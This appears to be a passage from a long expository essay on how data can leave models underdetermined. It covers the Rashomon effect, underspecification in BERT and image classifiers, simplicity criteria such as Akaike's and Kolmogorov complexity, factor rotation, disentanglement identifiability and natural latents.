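Procedural multiplicity has no close counterpart in the philosophical debate. Two runs of an algorithm may return different models even if a single model fits the data best. Restricting the class of models can also lead researchers to different results. Suppose that y = x² and that two researchers, not knowing this, each fit a straight line. If the first takes measurements spread evenly between x = 0 and x = 1, her best line has a slope of 1. If the second does the same between x = 1 and x = 2, his has a slope of 3. Each line is the best fit to its own data, and more measurements over the same ranges will not make the slopes agree, so the researchers need a class that includes curves.

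### Different data

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, use an epidemic to show how early data can leave a forecast open. In a standard model, each infected person infects β others per day while almost everyone is still susceptible, and remains infectious for D days on average. Early in the epidemic, infections therefore grow at a daily rate of β − 1/D. Suppose that the case counts show a rate of 0.25. Then we could have

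β = 0.3 and D = 20, since 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.25

β = 0.75 and D = 2, since 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25

Both pairs of values fit the early counts equally well. But with the first pair, each early case infects 0.3 × 20 = 6 others in total, and the model predicts that about 53% of the population will be infected at the peak. With the second pair, each early case infects 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 others, and the predicted peak is about 6%. More precise counts from the first weeks would hardly help distinguish the pairs. Doctors could do so by recording how long patients stay infectious, which measures D directly. Later case counts would also distinguish them, but would arrive too late for planning hospital beds.

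Observations can also leave open what causes what. Suppose that we measure children's screen time (X), lack of sleep (Y) and irritability (Z), and consider three causal structures:

- X → Y → Z: screen time costs children sleep, and lack of sleep makes them irritable.
- X ← Y ← Z: irritability costs children sleep, and tired children spend more time on screens.
- X ← Y → Z: lack of sleep causes both screen time and irritability.

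All three imply that screen time and irritability are independent among children who sleep equally badly, although the two are normally correlated in the whole group. We can see why observation can't separate the structures by writing down the probability of any combination of values under each:

P(x) P(y|x) P(z|y) = P(z) P(y|z) P(x|y) = P(y) P(x|y) P(z|y)

All of these expressions equal P(x, y) P(y, z) / P(y). If one structure can produce a set of data, so can the other two. Causal structures that imply the same independences are *Markov equivalent*.

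The structure X → Y ← Z, in which screen time and irritability each worsen children's sleep, is not equivalent to these, so observation can distinguish it from them. It implies that screen time and irritability are independent in the whole group but usually correlated among children who sleep equally badly. If a child sleeps badly despite little screen time, irritability becomes a more likely explanation.

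An experiment can separate the three equivalent structures. Suppose that researchers choose some children at random and get them to sleep longer:

| Structure | Does screen time change? | Does irritability change? |
|---|---|---|
| X → Y → Z | No | Yes |
| X ← Y ← Z | Yes | No |
| X ← Y → Z | Yes | Yes |

An experiment that changed only screen time would be less informative. It would affect sleep and irritability in the first structure but neither in the other two, so we couldn't tell the second structure from the third.

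The choice matters to a parent considering limiting screen time. Suppose the relationships are linear, the correlation between X and Y is 0.6, and the correlation between Y and Z is 0.5. Raising screen time by one standard deviation then raises irritability by 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 standard deviations in the first structure and has no effect in the other two. Breiman suggested averaging over good models to deal with the Rashomon effect, but D'Amour objects that averaging contradictory causal models rarely gives the right answer. Here the average effect would be 0.1, which is wrong under all three structures. Averaging does better when the models' errors cancel, as with the fertilizer models (2, 0) and (0, 2), whose average is the true model (1, 1).

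These inferences need assumptions of their own. The list of structures leaves out hidden common causes, such as a stressful home that makes children both sleepless and irritable. For the experiment, we must also assume that the researchers' method of lengthening sleep doesn't affect mood in some other way. Duhem's problem therefore arises for experiments too, though random assignment removes the need for many of the assumptions made in observational studies.

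Hidden causes can leave even the direction of an effect open. Suppose half of all patients take a drug, and 60% of them recover, compared with 40% of the rest. Perhaps healthier patients were more likely to take it. If everyone took the drug, the recovery rate would be at least 30%, because 60% of half the patients do recover with it, and at most 80%, if everyone in the other half would recover with it too. By the same reasoning, between 20% and 70% would recover if nobody took it. The drug's effect could be anything from −40 to +60 percentage points. The economist Charles Manski derived such bounds in 1990. Parikh treats the range as a Rashomon set with a tolerance of zero, because every value in it fits the observations exactly. Observing a million more patients wouldn't narrow the range, but assigning the drug at random would.

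### Equal test scores, different behavior

A training procedure is *underspecified* if it can return many models that do about equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. These models may behave differently under *distribution shift*, a difference between the training data and the data a model is later used on.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from the more familiar problem of misleading patterns in the training data. For example, one network for diagnosing skin cancer relied on the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The marks predicted cancer in the training data, so the most accurate model had to use them, and retraining would reproduce the fault. When a procedure is underspecified, a model without the fault may do just as well in training, and which model we get can depend on chance.

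The best-known demonstration comes from McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They fine-tuned the same version of BERT 100 times on MNLI, a dataset for testing whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out MNLI examples. On average, two models gave the same answer 93.1% of the time.

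McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. A model can do fairly well on MNLI by assuming that one sentence follows from another whenever all its words appear in the other. This shortcut fails for "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, with subject and object swapped, the models' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% and averaged 19%, compared with 50% for guessing.

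Other failures occurred in every run. No model got more than 4% right on passive sentences, where a model using the shortcut would wrongly infer "The senators helped the managers" from "The senators were helped by the managers". Success on swapped sentences depended heavily on chance, but the consistent failure on passives probably came from something the runs shared, such as the training data or the original BERT.

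*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports later findings about the same 100 models. The ones that did relatively well on word-overlap examples used grammatical structure, while the rest treated a sentence almost as an unordered collection of words. The two groups also lie in separate basins of the loss, which means roughly that steadily changing the weights of a model in one group into those of a model in the other makes the fit worse along the way. This is some evidence that training produced two different solutions to the task.

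The stress tests described earlier show the same pattern in image classifiers. D'Amour and colleagues ran them on 50 networks of a standard design, ResNet-50, that differed only in the random seed, which determines the random choices in training. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger collection of images. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between networks in brackets.

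| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Heavily pixelated photographs | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Photographs with altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Familiar objects in varied settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The altered images were hard for all the networks, but some classified them more accurately than others. Scores on ordinary photographs were only weakly related to scores on the altered ones, so choosing the network with the best ordinary score would not have reliably yielded a robust one. BiT was more accurate than ResNet-50 on every test, but its results varied more on images with altered contrast. More training data and a larger network improved performance but did not remove the multiplicity.

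Linear models have the same problem. D'Amour and colleagues also built 1,000 linear models that predict the pressure inside a person's eye from genetic variants. Many variants occur in clusters that are nearly always inherited together, so each model used a different variant from each cluster. The models did about equally well on British people, who made up most of the training data. Their performance varied far more on people from other backgrounds, and the models' rankings on the two groups were only weakly related (rank correlation 0.135).

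These studies date from 2019 and 2020, and their networks are tiny by current standards, so the percentages are weak evidence about the latest models. They do show that models with equal test scores can behave very differently. D'Amour recommends that researchers state more precisely what a model has to do, build in what they know about the subject, and design their data collection accordingly. A test on altered images provides different data, which can eliminate some of the tied models, but only if someone has thought of the relevant alteration.

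### Which random choices matter

A random seed affects several things at once. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) separated three of them: the starting weights, the order of the training data, and *dropout*, which switches off randomly chosen units during training. For each of five datasets, they trained groups of 100 networks in which only one of these varied, and another group in which all three varied.

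On the three tabular datasets, changing the starting weights made accuracy vary more than reordering the data or using dropout did, so fewer networks came close to the best one. But those networks disagreed about more individual cases than the networks in the larger Rashomon sets produced by reordering or dropout. They also differed more in which input features appeared to drive their predictions. The number of good models is therefore a poor measure of how much they disagree.

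On the two image datasets, the source of randomness mattered less than the task. The near-best networks disagreed on up to half of the test images in CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, and on fewer than 20% for pictures of clothing. Apicella and colleagues used one type of network for tables and another for images, so they can't tell whether the data or the type of network explains the difference between tables and images. As with the 1,100 logistic regressions that Marx and colleagues fitted, the full Rashomon set could be much more varied than the models that training produced.

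Fixing the random seed makes training produce the same network every time, which is useful for checking someone's work. But it doesn't give us a reason to trust that network over one trained from another seed.

### Whether accurate models have to be complicated

Breiman thought simple models were usually less accurate. If he was right, preferring the simplest model would usually mean giving up some accuracy. He called the conflict he saw between simplicity and accuracy "Occam". He graded decision trees A+ for interpretability but B for prediction. His random forests predict better, but nobody can follow how so many trees combine to produce an answer.

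Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, replies that Breiman was comparing complicated models with needlessly weak simple ones. Breiman's simple models were linear equations and trees from an algorithm that chooses splits by rules of thumb and never optimizes the whole tree. Modern algorithms can find much better trees of the same size. Rudin also counts an additive model as simple if it fits on an index card. In such a model, for example, the risk of reoffending can fall with age and then level off.

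She also argues that the Rashomon effect tends to remove the conflict, at least when outcomes are noisy. Two people with identical records may behave differently, so no model can predict their behavior perfectly. Noise makes a model's loss vary more from sample to sample, and complicated models do worse on new data because they partly fit the noise. Researchers respond by using simpler classes of models, in which a larger share of models perform nearly as well as the best one. If there are many good models, and simple functions can approximate complicated ones closely enough, some of the good models are probably simple.

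Experience with noisy data often supports Rudin. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at the company Fair Isaac, told Breiman that all his models with between 27 and 36 characteristics did equally well on test data. One of his scorecards slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman answered that this was an exception. When Rudin tried to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York from old electrical records and dispatchers' notes, complicated methods did no better than logistic regression. Engineers could also spot mistakes in the data by examining the simple model.

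Rudin limits her claim to noisy problems, and says that large neural networks dominate vision and language because these are not noisy. A photograph that contains a chair will always contain one. This explanation fits vision better than language. The next word of a text is often unpredictable even to an excellent reader, yet large networks predict it far better than any model that fits on an index card. Her claim therefore also requires that simple models can approximate the best complicated ones, and for language they apparently can't.

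Rudin's argument doesn't narrow the choice to a single model either. TreeFARMS lists many good trees for the COMPAS data, and although all are fairly small, they use different variables. Rudin doesn't infer causes from the simplest model, and prefers methods that estimate them without relying on any one model.

### Whether simplicity is evidence of truth

Quine thought that scientists can legitimately choose between theories on grounds other than fit. With Joseph Ullian, he listed virtues of a hypothesis, including simplicity, generality, modesty and conservatism (changing as few existing beliefs as possible). In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* he called such considerations pragmatic. A simple theory is easier to use and extend, but this doesn't make it more likely to be true. Quine also suggested in a 1963 essay that simple hypotheses may appear more successful than they are, partly because scientists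 tolerate larger deviations from them.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science*, a theory may be simpler because it posits fewer entities, has fewer adjustable parameters, makes fewer extra assumptions or gives a more unified explanation. These kinds of simplicity can conflict. Adams and Leverrier posited another planet to keep a simple law of gravity, but someone who cared only about the number of planets would have changed the law instead.

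Choosing what to simplify can also reflect social priorities. In *Values in Machine Learning*, Sterkenburg discusses the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson's argument that supposedly neutral virtues such as simplicity can carry social values. In her example, trials of a sleeping drug treated the male metabolism as standard, which simplified the analysis but led to women taking doses that were too high. Sterkenburg thinks this kind of argument overlooks good theoretical reasons for many choices in machine learning, although he agrees that putting them into practice also involves value judgments. The drug example shows that one simplifying assumption was harmful, but simplicity may still be a useful guide in other cases.

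Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober offered a more precise defense in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories* (1994). They drew on a result that the statistician Hirotugu Akaike published in 1973. Every adjustable parameter lets a curve fit some of the noise in the sample, so the best-fitting curve looks better than it is. Akaike showed that, in large samples and under standard assumptions, we can correct for this by scoring a family of curves as

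(log-likelihood of its best-fitting curve) − (number of adjustable parameters)

The log-likelihood measures fit, and higher is better. If the noise follows a bell curve with a known variance of 1, it equals minus half the sum of the squared errors, plus a constant that we can ignore. Suppose that the sum is 19 for the best straight line through 20 measurements and 17 for the best cubic curve. A line has two parameters and a cubic has four, so the scores are

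line: −9.5 − 2 = −11.5

cubic: −8.5 − 4 = −12.5

The cubic fits the sample better, but we should expect the line to predict new measurements better. If the cubic had reduced the sum of squared errors to 13, its score would have been −10.5, better than the line's. In general, an extra parameter improves the score only if it reduces the sum by more than twice the variance of the noise, so noisier data favor simpler curves. This is consistent with Rudin's experience.

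*Simplicity in Model Selection* describes Forster and Sober's paper as a revelation to philosophers, who had mostly treated simplicity as an obscure notion that called for deep insight rather than a rule. Their argument gives a reason to prefer simple models without assuming that the world is simple. But it concerns predictive accuracy rather than truth. Even if the true relationship is a cubic, the line may predict better when there are too few measurements to estimate the cubic's extra parameters well. The argument also assumes that the new data come from the same source as the old. And it gives no reason to choose between two models with the same fit and the same number of parameters, such as many of Breiman's five-variable equations.

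### Simplicity in a different language

Nelson Goodman showed in 1955 that judgments of simplicity can depend on vocabulary. In a version of his example, an emerald is *grue* if it is green and someone examines it before 2030, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "All emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, but they disagree about emeralds that nobody examines before 2030.

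The definition of "grue" mentions a date, but this doesn't make "green" simpler, because which word needs a date depends on the words we start with. Let *bleen* mean blue if examined before 2030 and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green", as grue if examined before 2030 and bleen otherwise. Goodman answered that we should rely on predicates that people have successfully used for predictions in the past. This describes what we do well, but by the same rule, a community that had always used "grue" should go on using it.

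The same trick works on Akaike's score. Take the three readings from before, with y = 0, 1 and 2 at x = 0, 1 and 2, and define a new quantity

u = y − x(x − 1)(x − 2)

At these three points u equals y, so the straight lines u = x and y = x both fit perfectly. Both belong to families with two parameters, u = a + bx and y = a + bx, so their scores are equal. However, u = x is the earlier cubic curve with c = 1, written in new terms, so at x = 3 it predicts that y will be 9, while y = x predicts 3. A learner who started with u could object that y was made up to suit the measurements, just as we may object to u, since she would have to define y as u + x(x − 1)(x − 2).

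Perhaps we can avoid this by measuring simplicity in a way that works for all languages. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin developed a measure that comes close. The complexity K(m) of a model m is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that writes it out. This length depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. If U and V are two general-purpose languages, we can write an interpreter in each that runs programs from the other. Let c be the length of the longer interpreter. Then for every model m,

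|K_U(m) − K_V(m)| ≤ c

If the length of any model's description differs by at most c bits between two languages, a model that is shorter than another by more than 2c bits in one language is also shorter in the other. For example, if c is 1,000 bits, two learners using these languages must agree on which model is shorter when the difference in either language is greater than 2,000 bits, but they may disagree when it is smaller.

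The constant c can be large enough to reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose that in language V model A takes 100 bits and model B takes 900. Now define a language U in which the digit 1 means "write out model B", while a 0 followed by any program in V does whatever that program does. In U, model B takes 1 bit and model A takes 101. An interpreter for U written in V must contain a full description of B, so c is at least about 900 bits and the theorem still holds. To exclude U as contrived, we need a standard for which languages are natural, and program length can't supply one without assuming a language first.

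A learner with a different language could therefore rank the same models differently without making a mistake. How long the disagreement lasts depends on the data. One common method chooses the model that gives the shortest total description:

(bits to describe the model) + (bits to describe the data with the model's help)

Suppose a learner's language makes the better-predicting model 800 bits longer than its rival, but the model saves 0.1 bits in encoding each new case. After 8,000 cases the saving makes up for the extra length, and from then on she prefers the same model as someone whose language favored it from the start. If the two models predict equally well, the saving is zero and her preference never changes. Likewise, a Bayesian who thinks one of two empirically equivalent theories a thousand times more probable than the other will keep that preference whatever data she sees.

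A neural network's design and training make some functions easier to reach than others, though training doesn't search for the shortest program. Training may therefore produce a model that a scientist would find contrived, even if it fits the same data as well as the scientist's own model. Finding an experiment for which the two models predict different results is usually a more useful way to choose between them than arguing about which is simpler.

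## When data fix the hidden variables of a model

A *latent variable* is an unobserved quantity in a model that helps explain what people observe. Two models can make the same predictions with different latent variables. A latent variable is *identifiable* if the data and stated assumptions fix it uniquely, or up to a stated class of transformations. *Towards Causal Representation Learning with Observable Sources as Auxiliaries* (2025) makes this precise by comparing models that give every possible observation the same probability. The data fix the latent variables up to a class of transformations if, for any two such models, a transformation in the class turns one model's latent variables into the other's. For example, the data might fix a temperature only up to the choice of zero and unit.

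### Rotating factors

Psychologists met this problem in the early twentieth century, when they tried to work out which mental abilities lie behind test scores. Suppose that many pupils take four tests, and that their scores depend on verbal ability V and mathematical ability M:

vocabulary = 0.8V + 0.6u₁

reading = 0.8V + 0.6u₂

arithmetic = 0.8M + 0.6u₃

algebra = 0.8M + 0.6u₄

The u terms stand for luck and for skills that matter in only one test. All the quantities on the right are independent, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The number 0.8 is the test's *loading* on the factor. To get the correlation between two tests, we multiply their loadings on each factor and add the products. This gives 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 for vocabulary and reading, the same for arithmetic and algebra, and 0 for a verbal test and a mathematical one.

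Now rotate the two factors by 45°:

G = (V + M)/√2 and D = (V − M)/√2

G is high for pupils who are good at everything, while D measures the contrast between their verbal and mathematical ability. The loadings become 0.8/√2, or about 0.57:

| Test | V | M | G | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.8 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Reading | 0.8 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Arithmetic | 0 | 0.8 | 0.57 | −0.57 |
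| Algebra | 0 | 0.8 | 0.57 | −0.57 |

The square of 0.8/√2 is 0.32, so two tests of the same kind still have a correlation of 0.32 + 0.32 = 0.64, and two tests of different kinds have a correlation of 0.32 − 0.32 = 0. If the factors follow bell curves, G and D are independent too, and the two models give every combination of scores the same probability. We can't choose between them by testing more pupils, and any other angle of rotation would have worked just as well.

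As descriptions of a pupil, the two pairs of factors differ only in notation, since we can calculate either pair from the other. But if we treat the factors as causes, the two pairs lead to different explanations. Suppose that a reading course raises pupils' scores on both verbal tests but on neither mathematical test. A psychologist who thinks V and M are the causes can say that the course raised one ability, while one who thinks G and D are the causes has to say that it raised two by exactly the same amount. This is a reason to prefer V and M, but we can't get it from the correlations alone.

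Charles Spearman had introduced the hypothesis that a single general factor, which he called *g*, is common to all mental abilities. If four tests share only one factor, with loadings a₁ to a₄, the correlation between tests i and j is aᵢaⱼ, and therefore

r₁₂r₃₄ − r₁₃r₂₄ = a₁a₂a₃a₄ − a₁a₃a₂a₄ = 0

Spearman used these *tetrad differences* to check whether one factor was enough. For vocabulary, reading, arithmetic and algebra, in that order, the difference is 0.64 × 0.64 − 0 × 0 = 0.41, so one factor is not enough.

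In his 1933 presidential address to the American Psychological Association, published as *The Vectors of Mind* (Thurstone, 1934), L. L. Thurstone complained that both sides misused this check. By his account, supporters of g blamed the tests when the differences were not zero, while opponents concluded that there was no g. He thought nonzero differences meant that the tests share more than one factor, one of which might still be intelligence. He also noted that researchers could easily assemble several sets of tests that each pass the check, with a different common factor in each. Spearman responded by treating the factor behind perceptual tests as the general one. Thurstone called this choice "statistically arbitrary" because one could equally well start from verbal or arithmetical ability.

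Thurstone compared factors to the components of a motion. We can describe a particle's motion with one arrow or with several along different axes, and he thought it made no sense to ask how many components there "really" are. He was right about factors as summaries of correlations, but it does make sense to ask how many causes there are, since the reading course could give us evidence about them.

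Unlike the four tests above, real mental tests are nearly always positively correlated. Thurstone accepted that this justified speaking of a common factor of intelligence, but it doesn't remove the ambiguity. If V and M have a correlation of 0.5, a verbal and a mathematical test have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.32. A general factor with loadings of 0.69 and an independent contrast factor with loadings of ±0.4 give the same correlations: 0.48 + 0.16 = 0.64 for two tests of the same kind and 0.48 − 0.16 = 0.32 for one of each. In a 1935 book, Thurstone proposed choosing a rotation with *simple structure*, in which each test has large loadings on few factors, even if the factors are then correlated. In the four-test example, this rule selects V and M.

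Neither pair of factors has to correspond to anything in the mind. *A Gaggle of g's* describes the views of Godfrey Thomson, who thought of the mind as a mass of countless influences that no analysis could divide neatly into factors. Suppose there are thousands of small independent abilities, and each test draws on a random 64% of them. Any two tests then share about 64% of their abilities and have a correlation of about 0.64. A single general factor with a loading of 0.8 on every test would produce the same correlations.

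### When the data depend on the factors nonlinearly

The rotation problem is less severe if the factors don't follow bell curves. Suppose V and M are independent and each is either 1 or −1 with equal probability. If V + M is 2, both are 1, so V − M is 0. If V + M is 0, V − M is either 2 or −2. So G and D are uncorrelated but not independent, and a researcher who insists on independent factors can reject them. *Independent component analysis* uses this to recover factors up to their order, sign and scale. It works when the observations are weighted sums of the factors, but most neural networks allow far more complicated relationships.

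A representation is *disentangled* if each of its coordinates tracks one of the factors behind the data. In pictures of a disk, for instance, one coordinate might give the disk's position and another its size. Researchers hoped that networks could learn such representations from unlabeled images. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that this is impossible in general without assumptions about both the models and the data.

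The proof constructs a second model that generates the same data from entangled factors. Suppose the disk's position and size are independent and each is spread evenly between 0 and 1. One picture has position 0.84 and size 0.5.

1. Replace each number with the point on a standard bell curve that has the same percentile. The pair becomes roughly (1, 0).
2. Rotate by 45°, which gives (0.71, 0.71).
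3. Turn both numbers back into percentiles, which gives (0.76, 0.76).

If we do this to every picture, the new coordinates are also independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. A second model can pick a pair of new coordinates at random, reverse the three steps, and draw the disk as the first model does. It produces the same pictures as the first, with the same frequencies. But to move the disk without changing its size, we have to change both new coordinates. So a representation that is disentangled relative to one model is entangled relative to the other, and we can't tell from the pictures which model produced them. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that this is true even with infinitely many pictures.

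These factors are not normally distributed, but the second model can still reproduce the same observations because we allowed it to be nonlinear. According to *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025), Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen found in 1999 that infinitely many entangled solutions can reproduce the same observations, even when the true factors are independent.

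Locatello and colleagues also tested existing methods. The methods produced the statistical properties they were designed to optimize, but the researchers could not tell which of the trained models were well disentangled without using labels. More disentangled representations also didn't seem to reduce the number of examples needed for later tasks. The theorem concerns arbitrary data, however, and *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the paper, stresses that disentanglement may be possible in practice because real data have structure that the theorem doesn't take into account. A network may also happen to learn position and size rather than the scrambled coordinates, but the pictures alone wouldn't show that it had.

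### What restores identifiability

A change in conditions can reveal the right rotation. Suppose that V and M follow bell curves and have a variance of 1 at one school. At a second school, pupils differ more in verbal ability, so V has a variance of 4, but the tests depend on V and M as before. V and M are still uncorrelated there, but the covariance of G and D is

(4 − 1)/2 = 1.5

V and M are the only pair, among all the rotations, that is uncorrelated at both schools. If both variances had risen to 4, comparing the schools would not have distinguished V and M from the other rotations. Theorems of this kind therefore assume that conditions change in sufficiently varied ways.

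Recent work extends this idea to *causal representation learning*, in which latent variables may influence one another. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) proves that if the causal mechanisms vary enough between environments and some other conditions hold, the data fix which latent variables influence which, apart from their labels. The proof does not assume a specific form for the function that turns latent variables into observations. The data do not always fix the variables themselves, because a recovered variable may combine the true one with some others, depending on the causal structure. We could therefore learn that one hidden cause influences another without being able to measure either separately.

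*Causal Discovery for Linear Models with Latent Confounding* (2026) lists other kinds of extra information that researchers use: interventions, changes over time, several views of the same thing, hierarchical structure and limits on the possible causal relations. If only the disk's position changed between frames of a video, both scrambled coordinates would have to change, which would count against them. Another option is to assume *sparsity*, meaning that each observation depends on few latent variables, or that few of them change at once. *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2026) describes methods that place such limits on how observations depend on the latent variables. Thurstone's simple structure is an early version of this idea.

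All these results depend on assumptions that may be false. If the second school's vocabulary test also required arithmetic, comparing the schools could lead us to the wrong factors. We can check the consequences of some assumptions. For example, with data from a third school, we could see whether V and M are still uncorrelated there. Other assumptions, such as independence between the true factors, may be hard to test unless we already know the factors.

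### Natural latents

The results so far concern recovering the variables that produced the data. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one agent can be sure that its concepts translate into another's, even if neither knows how the data arose. Their agents, Alice and Bob, have probabilistic models of the world with different latent variables, but both models give the same probability to every combination of values of two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂.

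Suppose X₁ and X₂ describe the molecules in two well-separated regions of a gas at equilibrium. Alice explains the gas in terms of its temperature, which approximately satisfies two conditions.

*Mediation* means that the latent variable Λ explains all the dependence between the parts. Once we know its value, neither part tells us anything more about the other:

P(x₁, x₂ | λ) = P(x₁ | λ) P(x₂ | λ)

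Fast molecules in one region suggest that those in the other are fast too, unless we already know the temperature, in which case the first region gives us no further information about the second.

*Redundancy* means that we can work out the latent variable from either part alone:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

The speeds of a trillion molecules determine the temperature of a simple gas to within about one part in a million. At room temperature and pressure, a cube about a thirtieth of a millimeter wide holds that many molecules, so any larger region is more than enough.

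A latent variable that satisfies both conditions is a *natural latent*. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's latent variable is natural, it is a function of any latent variable Bob could use that satisfies mediation. The central step is to show that a mediator determines any redundant variable.

To see why, suppose that Bob's latent variable has some value λ. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are independent given λ, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. By redundancy, f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are always equal. If they could still take two values given λ, with probabilities p and 1 − p, they would differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is greater than zero unless p is 0 or 1. But they never differ, so only one of the two values is possible. The same argument rules out three or more values, so Bob's λ determines Alice's latent variable.

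This works even if Bob has never heard of temperature. If he describes the gas by the average energy of its molecules, he can calculate the temperature. He could even use a complete record of every molecule in the first region. The record trivially satisfies mediation, because once he knows everything about the first region, he can't learn anything more from it about the second. He could calculate Alice's temperature from his record, but she could not reconstruct the record from the temperature. If both agents use natural latents, each can calculate the other's latent from their own.

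The converse of the theorem also holds. Suppose that Alice's latent variable satisfies mediation, and that she wants a guarantee that Bob can calculate it whatever mediator he uses. Bob might use X₁ or X₂ itself as his mediator, so each must determine her latent variable on its own, which is the redundancy condition. A natural latent is therefore the only kind of mediator that comes with this guarantee. We have to assume mediation because a constant is a function of everything but explains nothing.

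Wentworth and Lorell show that the theorem also holds approximately. They measure errors in bits. If a yes-or-no variable has probability p of being "yes", our uncertainty about it is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 if we know the answer. In one of their examples, a coin of unknown bias lands heads with a probability that could be anything from 0 to 1, all values being equally likely. Someone flips it 1,000 times, notes whether most of the flips were heads, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two majorities nearly always agree, unless the coin is close to fair. On average, someone who knows one batch has only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other. The theorem implies that the coin's bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

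### Rain in two villages

Equal predictions are not enough when no good natural latent exists. Suppose that it rains on half of all days in each of two neighboring villages, and that the villages have the same weather on 90% of days. Alice's latent variable is whether it rains in the first village, and Bob's is whether it rains in the second. They give every combination of rain and dryness the same probability, and each latent variable explains all the dependence between the villages. But if Alice learns that it is raining in Bob's village, her uncertainty about her own is still

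h(0.1) = 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.9 × 0.15 ≈ 0.47 bits

Bob has the same uncertainty about his village if he knows only Alice's latent variable.

No exact natural latent can explain the weather in the two villages, because all four combinations of wet and dry are possible. Such a latent must be redundant, meaning that it has the same value whether we work it out from the first village or the second. If the first village is dry, the second may be wet or dry, so the latent must have the same value in both cases. The same is true if the first village is wet. The latent is therefore a constant, so it carries no information about the weather.

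*Two classical answers to what do two variables share* connects this to results in information theory from the 1970s. In such a case, one can read off 0 bits with certainty from both variables, the variables share about 0.53 bits statistically, and the simplest complete explanation of their dependence carries about 0.87 bits. Here, that explanation is a regional weather variable that matches each village's weather on 94.7% of days, with mismatches occurring independently in the two villages. The villages then agree on 0.947² + 0.053² ≈ 90% of days, as required.

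The table compares four choices of latent variable. The second column shows how much of the dependence between the two villages' weather the variable leaves unexplained. The third shows how much the first village's weather would add to our knowledge of the variable if we already knew the second's, and the last shows the same quantity with the villages swapped. All the numbers are in bits.

| Latent variable | Unexplained dependence | Added by the first village | Added by the second village |
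|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 0.53 | 0 | 0 |
| Rain in the first village | 0 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Rain in the second village | 0 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Regional weather | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

A natural latent would have zeros in all three columns. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* proves that the last two columns always add up to the information that the latent variable carries about both villages, minus the information that the villages share, plus the unexplained dependence. For the regional weather, this is 0.87 − 0.53 + 0 = 0.34. A variable that explains all the dependence between the villages therefore meets the redundancy condition only if it carries no more information about them than they share.

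More observations of the same hidden cause can solve the problem. Suppose the whole region is either wet or dry each day, and each village has nine gauges, each independently right 90% of the time. The majority of gauges in one village is then wrong on fewer than one day in a thousand, which leaves at most about 0.01 bits of uncertainty about the region's weather. This makes the regional weather close to a natural latent. Temperature works so well for the same reason, because each region of gas contains a vast number of molecules.

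Continuous quantities pose more of a problem. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* considers two quantities that follow bell curves and have a correlation of ρ. Any variable that explains all their dependence leaves an average redundancy error of at least ½ log₂(1 + ρ) bits per quantity. This minimum rises toward half a bit as ρ approaches 1, but drops to zero when the two are identical. The half bit also appears when Alice and Bob each roll the same biased die many times. If Alice learned Bob's results, she would have twice as much data, halving the variance of her estimate of the die's bias. She would gain half a bit of information, however many times they had already rolled it.

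This result qualifies Wentworth and Lorell's use of a die's bias as an example of an approximate natural latent. The problem is limited, though, because the half bit concerns finer and finer detail as the runs get longer. With long enough runs, Alice and Bob will nearly always agree about the bias to two decimal places, even though each could still learn more about the later digits from the other's rolls.

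The theorem also requires that we can calculate the latent variable from the observations, at least approximately. With one observation per village, the regional weather is a *stochastic* latent variable, because the observations make some values more probable than others without determining the value. Wentworth and Lorell once thought they had proved that a good stochastic natural latent always implies a good deterministic one, but Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a flaw in the proof. *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, a post by Lorell from August 2026, gives a new proof, developed with language models and checked by the proof-verification program Lean. It shows that if a stochastic latent variable has a total error of ε, some deterministic function of the observations has a total error of at most 1,771ε.

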